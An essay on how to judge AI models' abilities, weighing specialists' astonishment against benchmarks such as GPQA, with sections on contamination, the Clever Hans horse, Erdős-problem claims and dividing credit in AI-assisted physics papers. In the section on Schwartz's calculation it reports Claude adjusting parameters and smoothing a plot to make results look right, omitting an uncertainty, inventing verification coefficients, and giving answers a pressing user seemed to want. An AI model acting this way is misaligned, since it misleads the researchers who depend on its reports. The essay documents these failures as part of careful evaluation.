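# Expert astonishment and the measurement of AI ability

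## Two ways of judging what an AI model can do

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new versions of their large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, several times a year. Some people judge a new model by giving it a fixed set of problems and counting how many it gets right. Others try it on a piece of their own work, such as a proof or a difficult bug, and report whether it amazed them.

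A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. An impression is the informal judgement a specialist forms after seeing some of a model's output, without set questions or a scoring rule. A specialist is someone with research-level or professional knowledge of the subject, who may know nothing about AI. The release of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in March 2024, produced examples of both.

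### Two physicists and Claude 3 Opus

That month the quantum physicist Kevin Fischer wrote on X that Claude was "one of the only people ever to have understood" the last paper of his doctorate. According to Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, he had asked it to solve "the problem of stimulated emission exactly", and only Fischer had come up with the solution, which used quantum stochastic calculus.

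Stimulated emission is the process behind the laser. A photon meets an atom that holds extra energy, and the atom gives up that energy as a second photon identical to the first. Physicists usually calculate this with approximations that treat the light as a small disturbance of one precise frequency. Real photons come in pulses with a length and a shape, and an exact answer has to follow the pulse and the atom together while they trade energy. Fischer (2018), in *Exact calculation of stimulated emission driven by pulsed light*, managed this with quantum stochastic calculus, a set of rules for integrating equations in which a quantum system takes in noise from its surroundings. He wrote the chance that a pulse of n photons leaves as n + 1 photons of exactly the same shape as a sum over alternating emissions and absorptions. For short pulses with many photons the sum shrinks to

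P ≈ sin²(√(4γτn)),

where γ is the rate at which the atom and the light interact and τ is the length of the pulse. The atom and the pulse pass one unit of energy back and forth, and the outcome depends on where in that cycle the pulse moves on.

This is very probably the paper Fischer meant, and it had been public since June 2018. Anthropic trained the model on internet text up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), five years after the paper appeared. Testers call it contamination when a test question or its answer appears in a model's training material. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can say whether the paper was in it. But Fischer's request nearly repeats the paper's title, which would help a model recall it. The method was also less rare than Live Science suggests, since Fischer himself cites a 2016 paper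 that used the same kind of equations for systems hit by two photons. None of this proves that Claude was reciting, but it means we cannot tell from Fischer's astonishment whether the model worked out the solution or had read it.

The same week, Guillaume Verdon, a quantum-computing researcher at the company Extropic, reported that Claude 3 Opus had rebuilt one of his quantum algorithms in two prompts. The model is less likely to have seen this algorithm in training. *Quantum Dynamical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Lockwood, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), which Verdon co-wrote, presented it in March 2024, about seven months after the training data ended.

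The algorithm draws random samples from a probability distribution. An older method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the current sample as a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. It gives the particle a random push, calculates where it rolls, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that keeps the samples consistent with the distribution. Verdon's group uses a quantum computer to move the particle. They prepare a quantum state that represents the current sample, let it evolve as a quantum particle would on the same landscape, and measure where it ends up.

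That paper could not have been in Claude's training text, but the work it builds on could have been. Lockwood and colleagues write that their algorithm builds directly on a 2023 paper, which used quantum simulation to propose moves between discrete states, and on a 2019 paper by Verdon and others, which supplied the continuous motion. Both were public before August 2023. Claude still had to combine them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and how impressive that is depends on how much of the combination was already in Verdon's two prompts. Even so, Verdon's report is better evidence of new work than Fischer's.

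Both men described performance, meaning what a model did on one occasion. Capability is what it can do reliably over a stated range of tasks. Readers of posts like these tend to infer capability from performance, but a single success does not justify that inference.

### How GPQA works

Live Science reported Fischer's verdict along with Claude 3 Opus's score of about 60% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Skilled non-experts with web access score 34% on the test, and experts score 65 to 74%.

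GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein of New York University and seven colleagues released the test in November 2023. According to *GPQA*, from the open-source test library Inspect Evals, the full set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. Several experts then reviewed each question and tried questions from outside their own fields, so that the makers could tell whether the questions were hard for non-specialists. *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits the test's long useful life to that expensive process. The experts working outside their fields could use the internet and spent more than half an hour on a question, but they scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

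Most published scores, including Claude's, come from a subset called Diamond. According to *GPQA Diamond*, by the testing company Vals AI, this subset contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. There are 198 of them. A typical question states how long two quantum states last and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell them apart. A physicist knows that a short-lived state has no precise energy, and can find the answer with one line of arithmetic. Someone who doesn't know this would have little idea what to search for online.

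The tester asks the model to reason step by step and to finish with a sentence naming one letter. A program then scores the answer by that letter alone, so a lucky guess gets full marks and good reasoning with a slip at the end gets none.

Even with rules this strict, Claude 3 Opus's GPQA score depends on how the model is tested. Anthropic reports 50.4% when the model answered each question once with no examples, and 53.3% when the prompt included five worked examples. The 59.5% behind the headline figure came from asking the model each question 32 times and taking its most common answer, whereas the human figures are for people answering individually. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts that testers use to get a model's best work, and here changing it raised the score by about nine points.

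The scores are also noisy. Anthropic found that they fluctuated from run to run, so it averaged ten runs and shuffled the order of the options in each. Averaging does not reduce the error that comes from having few questions. With 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points from the choice of questions alone.

The comparison with people is also looser than it looks because the scores cover different questions. The 65% expert score in Inspect Evals is for all 448 questions, while Claude answered only the 198 Diamond questions, which Rein's group had kept because experts got them right and most outsiders did not. A fair comparison requires people to answer the same questions as the model. OpenAI made one six months later, when it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 was the first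 model to beat them, scoring 77.3% with one answer per question.

In March 2024, the risk of contamination was about the same for GPQA as for Verdon's algorithm. GPQA's makers wrote new questions and published them three months after Claude's public training data ended, so memory is a poor explanation for Claude's score. Later models may have seen the questions, which have been on the web ever since. These scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the leading models all score near the maximum.

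### Depth and breadth

A specialist can check an argument line by line, whereas GPQA's scoring program checks only the letter of the chosen answer. Fischer could judge whether each step followed, whether the method was right and whether the answer missed the point. He could also ask for an open-ended derivation of the kind physicists do in their work, which no multiple-choice test contains.

That depth comes from a very small area of knowledge. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, the physicist Jakub Krys describes nearly scrolling past an announcement of a new AI result in physics before he saw that it concerned the subject he had studied for four years. He knew more than half the papers in the bibliography. He writes that he had never before been able to judge AI at the edge of scientific knowledge with such confidence, and even then he had to open his thesis again and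 spend many hours on it. He would have had little to say about a result in cosmology.

Specialists can also give judgments that can't be expressed as a score. In 2026 the physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude on a long calculation in particle physics, which he chose partly because he was confident he could do it himself. His account, *Vibe physics*, describes Claude as impressive but sloppy enough to need an expert to check its work. A researcher deciding whether to use Claude would learn more from this account than from a percentage. Anthropic makes Claude and published the account, which is a reason for some caution about the praise, though less about the complaints.

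Any one impression covers little of what a model can do. Fischer's post concerns one problem in quantum optics. It doesn't show whether the model could solve a related problem, or the same problem again the next day. Fischer also knew he was reading Claude's work, a weakness that researchers can remove by hiding the author and fixing the marking scheme beforehand. Physicists whose thesis problems Claude got wrong that week had less reason to post about it, so the reported successes are weaker evidence, to a degree that depends on how many people tried.

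Benchmarks do much better here. GPQA covers three sciences, and anyone can run it again, which isn't possible with Fischer's astonishment. Epoch AI has rerun it to check the scores that AI companies publish about their own models, and in a number of cases its score was within about three points of the company's. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis separately tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and got 94.4% and 95.3%, a gap of less than two questions.

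A benchmark may measure the wrong thing very precisely. Test-makers like questions that are short, in plain text and easy to mark, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that important work seldom comes in that form. One Epoch AI researcher tried to get AI to do his own job. His tasks included rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset, and a program can't mark either one by checking for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. When o1 outscored the experts, OpenAI said the model was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", but cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

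Models show jaggedness, meaning that a model can succeed at a hard task and fail at one that people find easier. This makes the gap between test and job matter more, because a high score on hard questions doesn't show that a model can handle easier ones. In the spring of 2026, when the leading models were scoring close to the maximum on GPQA, staff at Epoch AI laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked models to identify the step of the manual where each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. In the group's informal trials, people could do the task in well under half an hour.

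Jaggedness distorts impressions at least as much, since a specialist tests only one area. In a comment on *Claude doesn't want to die*, a post about the Claude 3 release, one user complains that Claude could never work out the inverses of musical chords by a simple rule, even when given the full chart. Fischer and this user could both be right about what they saw. A benchmark's average can hide the same unevenness, but the tester can break the score down by subject. For instance, o1 scored 77.3% overall on GPQA Diamond, with 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry.

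### Astonishment depends on the observer

The most important difference for reading reports like Fischer's is that astonishment depends on the observer as well as the model. It measures how far a result is from what the observer expected, whereas a score of 50.4% is the same whoever runs the test.

When Claude 3 was released, two experts judged the same output differently because they had different expectations. Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, was testing whether the model could find one sentence about pizza toppings hidden in a large collection of documents about programming languages and startups. Claude found it, and added that the line seemed so out of place that someone might have planted it as a joke or a test. Albert was impressed and wrote about the model's "meta-awareness". Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute was not impressed, and told Live Science that he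 expected language models to get better at spotting out-of-context text, which he called a clean, well-specified problem. He thought a person would have made the same remark about a test, so a model trained on human writing would too.

A report of amazement can come from a very good result or from low expectations, and the report alone does not show which. Conversely, someone who has heard that a model is a genius may be disappointed by work that would have amazed them a year earlier.

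Fischer's expectation seems to have come from comparing Claude with people, very few of whom, he said, had understood his paper. But most people don't understand a paper on quantum stochastic calculus because they have never studied the subject. A model trained on a large share of the public internet has different gaps, so a paper that few physicists understand may not be hard for Claude. Rein also compared the model with people when he commented on its GPQA score, stressing that PhDs from other fields get 34% even with the internet. But his expectation was a published number, which readers can inspect and dispute.

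Expectations also rise as models improve. In 2024 a single derivation was enough to astonish Fischer. By 2026 Schwartz was asking every leading model to write a complete research paper from one prompt, including the derivation, numerical checks and final plot. The models fell short, which he called predictable.

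## Finding out what the specialist saw and what the model did

A post like Fischer's gives the result and the reaction, and leaves out most of what happened in between. To find out what the model contributed, a reader has to reconstruct the session. The steps are best taken in this order:

1. Get the transcript, with every prompt, every file the specialist supplied and the exact name of the model.
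2. Mark each prompt that gave away something about the answer. "That's wrong, try again" counts.
3. Search for the answer in print, starting with the specialist's own papers, and compare the dates with the end of the model's training data. Check whether the model could search the web.
4. Write down who chose the problem, who had the main idea, who did the calculation and who checked it.
5. Compare the model's first draft with the final version, and list what the specialist corrected.

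It also helps to know whether the specialist has ties to the company that made the model. A physicist employed by the company can be honest and still have more reason to publish a success than a failure.

### Getting the transcript

In early 2026 a group of physicists published two papers they had worked on with OpenAI's models. One was about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the other about gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. The group released its conversation with GPT-5.2 Pro for the graviton paper but not for the gluon paper.

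Krys, who wrote his thesis on gluon calculations and had no part in either paper, read the graviton transcript. He had expected a long exchange in which the physicists corrected the model's mistakes and pointed it to the right theorems, but he found mostly encouragement. The physicists pasted in the full source of the gluon paper, told the model to study two of its appendices, and asked it to "generalize this paper to the gravity case". They also gave it two warnings about relations that differ between gluons and gravitons. Many later prompts were as simple as "go ahead" and "yes please do that".

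A few short prompts contained physics. One told the model to simplify an expression with the matrix tree theorem, which turns a sum over branching networks into a single determinant. Another asked for conditions under which the result would simplify further, and suggested putting certain variables in a particular order. Krys sees "basically no strong steering" in the conversation. That seems fair for the short prompts, but the biggest help came at the start, when the gluon paper gave the model a complete worked example to adapt. Krys knows this and is still impressed, because the gravity case needs different theorems at every step.

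The transcript also let him date the work. A number in the conversation's web address encodes its start date, 17 February, five days after the gluon paper came out. The graviton paper followed on 4 March. Krys thinks that without AI the same ideas and proofs would have taken a few weeks at best, and possibly months.

Even this record has gaps. It contains GPT-5.2 Pro's replies but not the summaries of its reasoning that a user sees. The physicists also mention an unreleased OpenAI model without describing what it did for the graviton paper, and Krys can only assume that it produced much of two appendices. For the gluon paper, he had to guess what the physicists typed.

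When nobody will release a transcript, the prompts alone are still worth requesting, because anyone with access to the same model can rerun them.

### Listing the hints

A specialist who knows the answer can give it away without noticing. The classic case is a horse.

In 1904 visitors came to a Berlin courtyard to watch Hans, a Russian trotting horse, do arithmetic. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins and a counting frame. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Von Osten charged nothing, and other people could get correct answers from the horse when von Osten was away, which made a trick unlikely.

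That September a commission of thirteen men examined Hans. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They agreed that nobody was signalling to the horse on purpose, and they ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people misread this to mean that the experts believed Hans could think, and Stumpf later complained about it. The commission had found no signal that its members knew how to look for, and it recommended a proper investigation.

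Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst carried out the experiments that autumn. In *Clever Hans*, he describes asking the horse the same kinds of question under two conditions. In one the questioner knew the answer, and in the other nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
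|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word among several | 100% right (14 trials) | 0% right (12 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer. He got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders hid the questioner. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and worked out why. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

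His earlier attempts with blinders show how easily a careless test can miss a hint. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, compared with 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind, so Hans appeared to answer about 53% of questions correctly without seeing anyone, which looks like a real but unreliable gift for arithmetic.

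Someone chatting with a language model can signal the right answer in text. A user who writes "Are you sure?" after a wrong formula and "great, continue" after a right one tells the model which formula to keep. A specialist who asks for revisions until the correct answer appears, and then stops, gives the same kind of signal as von Osten, whose head movements showed his horse when to stop tapping. Schwartz noticed something similar with Claude. When he pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it.

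Pfungst also supplied the remedy. Someone who doesn't know the answers can ask the questions, or the specialist can write all the prompts before seeing any reply. If the model does as well as before, its earlier success didn't depend on the hints. Unlike Hans, a model may well pass, so finding a hint in a transcript is a reason to run this test rather than dismiss the result.

### Searching for earlier publication

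Claude may have taken Fischer's answer from his own paper. Specialists tend to test models on problems they have already solved, so their own publications are the first place to look.

In 2024, Kyle Kabasares, a NASA physicist, tested OpenAI's o1 on the code from his doctorate on black holes. According to Astana Hub, a technology site in Kazakhstan, o1 recreated the code in an hour from six prompts. Kabasares had needed about ten months, and the model's speed surprised him.

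Universities generally publish doctoral theses, and a thesis describes what its code has to do. o1's training data could have included such a description, or Kabasares could have supplied one in his prompts. Either way, o1 would have been writing code to a specification, whereas a doctoral student also has to work out the specification. That extra work alone could account for a good part of the ten months. Reading the six prompts would show how much of the specification Kabasares supplied.

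Kabasares also pointed out that he had asked o1 to make up synthetic data for the program to run on, while his own code handled real astronomical observations. Those need further inputs and processing in other software, so he concluded that o1's code was only a starting point. The hour and the ten months were therefore spent on different jobs. The most useful cautions about the result came from Kabasares, who worked for NASA, not OpenAI.

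An answer can also be in print without the specialist knowing. That happened in October 2025 with the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he has also worked out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős stated unclearly.

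Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, repeated the news but described the ten problems as "previously unsolved", as quoted in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025). Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder, a news site about AI, explains that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

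GPT-5 found papers that Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed. Finding an old proof that answers a question posed in different words is useful work, and Olson understated it by writing that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. But Weil's post credited GPT-5 with proving something new, which is a different ability.

Many cases fall between copying and inventing. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a problem's "degree of contamination" with earlier literature, a phrase they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, as mathematicians often do in legitimate research. When a search finds related papers, someone must still judge how far the model had to go beyond them.

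AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August the company released AI results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science, several of them posed by Erdős. That month Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called the solutions to his problems AI's greatest mathematical successes.

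Bloom, who had corrected Weil, then helped to test models on 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, which he chose for interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem and no human guidance. An answer counted only if it was a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. Two is a better result than it sounds, because no mathematician was known to have solved these problems.

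*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026 AI had, within a few months, solved or heavily helped to solve dozens of open mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Weil's claim was false in October 2025, but a year later similar claims were often true. Readers who remember only the embarrassment will now dismiss real results, so each new claim needs its own literature search.

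### Separating human and machine contributions

The gluon paper was new work, so the question there is who did which part of it.

When gluons collide, physicists calculate an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. They start with the simplest contributions, which they call tree-level because the diagrams for them have no closed loops. The amplitude also depends on each gluon's helicity, which is positive if its spin points along its direction of motion and negative if it points the other way. If exactly two gluons, i and j, have negative helicity, a famous formula from 1986 by Parke and Taylor reduces the whole sum of diagrams, apart from constant factors, to

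A = ⟨ij⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩…⟨n1⟩),

where ⟨ab⟩ is a number calculated from the momenta of gluons a and b. If only one gluon has negative helicity, the textbooks say that the tree-level amplitude is zero.

The textbook argument works by counting. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes the direction of its field, and every term in the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors by either a momentum or another polarisation vector. A tree diagram for n gluons contributes at most n − 2 momenta for n vectors, so at least two of the vectors must be multiplied together. With a single negative gluon, physicists can choose the vectors so that every such product is zero, and so every term is zero. But this choice involves dividing by some of the ⟨ab⟩ numbers, so the argument fails if the momenta line up in a special way that makes those numbers zero.

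Krys is almost certain, from the paper and from posts by Alex Lupsasca, one of its authors, that people found that loophole. The special alignment can't occur for real particles in ordinary spacetime, which has one dimension of time and three of space, but it can in a mathematical spacetime with two of each. Krys had used the textbook result throughout his doctorate, in computer code and by hand, and never thought to question it.

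The same people also did the first calculations. Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, reports that the team spent over a year on the problem and that one equation in the paper is a sum of 32 terms, each a product of four complicated factors. They suspected that the result had a simpler form but couldn't find it. They had tried ChatGPT the previous spring, and Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* quotes Andrew Strominger, the Harvard physicist in the group, as saying "it just fumbled".

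People and GPT-5.2 Pro then worked together to identify a narrower set of momenta for which the long expressions simplify to short products. From those examples, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which is the paper's main result. Krys rejects the objection that this is what a calculator does. Software can manipulate such expressions, but somebody has to know which manipulations to apply and in what order. He says this kind of work fills much of a PhD student's time, and he rates it as PhD-level skill and no higher.

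OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of GPT-5.2 reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and against a theorem about what happens when one particle's energy becomes very small. They spent a week going through the solution and writing it up. Krys labels this part "AI-only?" with a question mark because, although twelve hours of reasoning suggests that the model worked alone, he couldn't rule out human guidance without a transcript.

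Krys then tested whether a model could have found the loophole as well. He used Claude Opus 4.6, switched off its web search so that it couldn't find the paper, and ran each of three prompts three or four times:

- Asked whether the textbook argument always holds, Claude recalled the usual caveats and never considered special momenta.
- Told that somebody had found a flaw, it reasoned for much longer and still missed it. Krys thought its search more thorough than anything he could have done in a day.
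- Told that the argument fails for a particular arrangement of momenta, and asked which arrangement and in what kind of spacetime, it found the physicists' answer in every run.

This is close to Pfungst's method, since the question stays the same and only the help changes. It shows quite precisely what the human contributed. Claude could follow the idea once someone told it where to look, but it didn't look there unprompted, even when it knew there was a flaw. The test is limited, since Claude is a different model from the one behind the paper and Krys needed to know the answer to write the third prompt.

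He was still impressed, mainly because he compared the models with himself. He estimates that, given the third prompt, he would have had less than a 50% chance of finding the flaw even when he worked on amplitudes every day, and less than a 5% chance of finding the final proof without strong help. He could just about follow most of that proof, which he says combines knowledge from so many areas of the field that producing it would probably take an experienced team. He writes that he tried hard not to be impressed and failed. His praise for the graviton paper should count for less, because he estimates that he understands about 30% of it, compared with 90% of the gluon paper.

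Krys is a better witness than most people who spoke about the paper, because he tested a rival company's model and was not an author. Lupsasca works at OpenAI, and Strominger, his former doctoral adviser, came to the company at his invitation. Weil, whose Erdős post had gone wrong four months earlier, is a co-author. OpenAI's announcement also quoted two physicists from outside the project. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "clearly journal-level research". By November 2026 he was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, according to the company's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who works at the same institute as Guevara, had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas, and thought this example especially well suited to AI.

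These ties don't make the formula wrong, and anyone with the training can check it. The ties matter more for claims about how much the model did alone, because only the people involved know that. Nobody can know what would have happened without the model. Strominger acknowledged that his group might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have solved the problem.

### Looking for errors the specialist repaired

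A published paper shows the last draft, after somebody has removed the mistakes. Schwartz kept count of the work that led up to his calculation with Claude Opus 4.5, which took two weeks in December 2025, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Schwartz had picked a problem of the kind he gives to second-year graduate students. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a single number, the C-parameter. The distribution of that number has a kink where the usual approximations fail, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He couldn't edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini.

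Claude broke the project into 102 tasks and made a first pass through them in about two and a half hours. Within three days it had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In a later plot, Claude left out one standard source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

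The worst mistake was in the factorisation formula, on which all the later results depended. The formula splits a collision into parts that physicists can calculate separately: a hard part for the initial high-energy event, jet parts for the narrow sprays that come out of it, and a soft part for the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had copied a piece from a different physical system without adapting it to this one.

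Schwartz, who has written a textbook on the subject, didn't see the error at first because the formula looked natural. He found it while reviewing a revised draft and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. In two sentences, he told Claude that its collinear sector, the part describing the narrow sprays, was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and redid the calculations that followed.

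In a transcript those two sentences would look like minor help, no longer than some of the prompts in the graviton conversation, but only an expert could have written them. Counting prompts, or the words in them, is therefore a poor measure of human help. It is better to ask whether someone without the specialist's knowledge would have typed the same thing, as they easily could with "Go ahead" but not with "your collinear sector is wrong."

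Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to make. For instance, a correct result must not depend on certain arbitrary choices of energy scale, and it must agree with simpler known results in the right limit. Claude could carry out a check in about five minutes, where a student might need two weeks, and each one exposed more bugs. Asking other models to review the work helped, but in a few places Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms, and none of them could resolve a stray log(4π).

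His account also shows why the division of labour needs checking even when the specialist is candid. Schwartz writes in the paper's acknowledgements that Claude "performed all calculations", including the one-loop soft function, a main ingredient of the soft part. In the essay, he writes that Claude's calculation of this function rested on an unjustified assertion, and that GPT eventually solved the integral and Claude incorporated the answer. A reader who saw only the acknowledgements would credit Claude with a step that needed another company's model.

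The final plot looks much like the one Claude had doctored, except that it is correct. Nobody could have told the two apart by looking, so someone who saw only the doctored plot would have been just as impressed.

Schwartz judged that Claude worked at the level of a second-year graduate student. He estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Nobody did the project either way, so these times are his own guesses, and they appear in an essay that Anthropic published.

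He expected models to reach the level of a PhD or postdoctoral researcher around March 2027, and they have progressed at least that fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* reported that the model had completed a black-hole calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier but never solved. The model had also found the exact limit of the simplest version of a technique for testing theories of quantum gravity.

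Outsiders increasingly check results like these after release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts of three AI discoveries from October 2026 as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to work through them. The list of repairs for those manuscripts will have to come from these groups.

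## How much one striking result should change an estimate

Even if a specialist gives no hints, releases the whole transcript and finds no earlier solution in print, the model may still have been lucky. A success by a model that solves one problem in a thousand can prompt the same excited post as a success by one that solves half, so to judge the role of luck, a reader needs to know how many attempts were made, including those nobody reported.

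### How many specialists would see a success

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, it gets k questions in a row wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses a metric called pass@k to measure the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

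Suppose, for illustration, that 200 specialists each try a new model on five questions, and the model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each question. Each specialist then has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of seeing at least one success, so about 82 of them will. If the chance per question is 1%, about 10 will. Even then, at least one specialist will almost certainly see a success, because the chance that the model fails all 1,000 questions is about 1 in 23,000.

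Suppose 200 experts ask a model a total of 1,000 questions, and it fails 99 in 100. About ten experts would still have a striking result to post, and they could report it without exaggerating. If the other 190 post nothing, the public sees about ten successes and no failures.

Some questions are harder than others, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own success rate and averages over them. This variation matters here because a specialist's five questions probably resemble one another. In the extreme case, the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. At a 10% success rate, 20 specialists would then see five successes each, instead of 82 seeing one or two. Fewer people would be amazed, but those who were would have good reason to trust the model in their own field.

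### Which results people share

While GPT-5.2 Pro was solving some of its first Erdős problems in January, Terence Tao (2026) warned of a strong bias against reporting failures. He wrote that people whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem have little incentive to report it, and that when they do, the news is less likely to go viral. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record failures as well as successes. The database showed a success rate on Erdős problems of "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, even that rate amounts to roughly ten solutions, mostly to the easy problems.

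The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covered both the success and the wider set of attempts in its headline. Tao thought the new proof was perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open mathematical problem, but most attempts still failed.

Company announcements have often reported successes without the number of attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, it put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying "yes we did try other major problems without success", which is candid but gives no number.

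In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which makes the success rate about 9%, including partial results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the 4,000. All three rates are remarkable for open problems, but a reader told only about the 372 problems could not have calculated any of them.

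The number of times the model tried each problem also matters. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which makes it less likely that each was the best of many runs. The most famous result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is an exception. Leech and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, it did not come from the standard procedure, so the 9% is weak evidence of how easily the model could produce another like it.

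A published ratio can mislead too if its numerator and denominator count different things. In a study of 700 Erdős problems marked as open, AI screening followed by expert review found solutions to 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the AI found eight of the solutions in the literature and only five seemed new. Those eight problems were not really open, so they do not belong in the denominator either.

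### The likelihood ratio

A success is evidence of a high success rate only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the rate were low. Greenberg and Travis M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S*, suggest asking how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A reader can then multiply their earlier odds on the hypothesis by this number, called the likelihood ratio, to get their new odds.

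A hypothetical reader thinks a model's success rate is either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. The table uses the same illustrative 200 specialists with five questions each.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the rate is 50% | Chance if the rate is 10% | Likelihood ratio, 50% against 10% | Reader's new belief in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model got one question right, chosen in advance | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
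| It got at least one of five right | 97% | 41% | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| At least one of 200 specialists saw a success | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| It got exactly one of five right | 16% | 33% | 1 to 2.1 | 32% |

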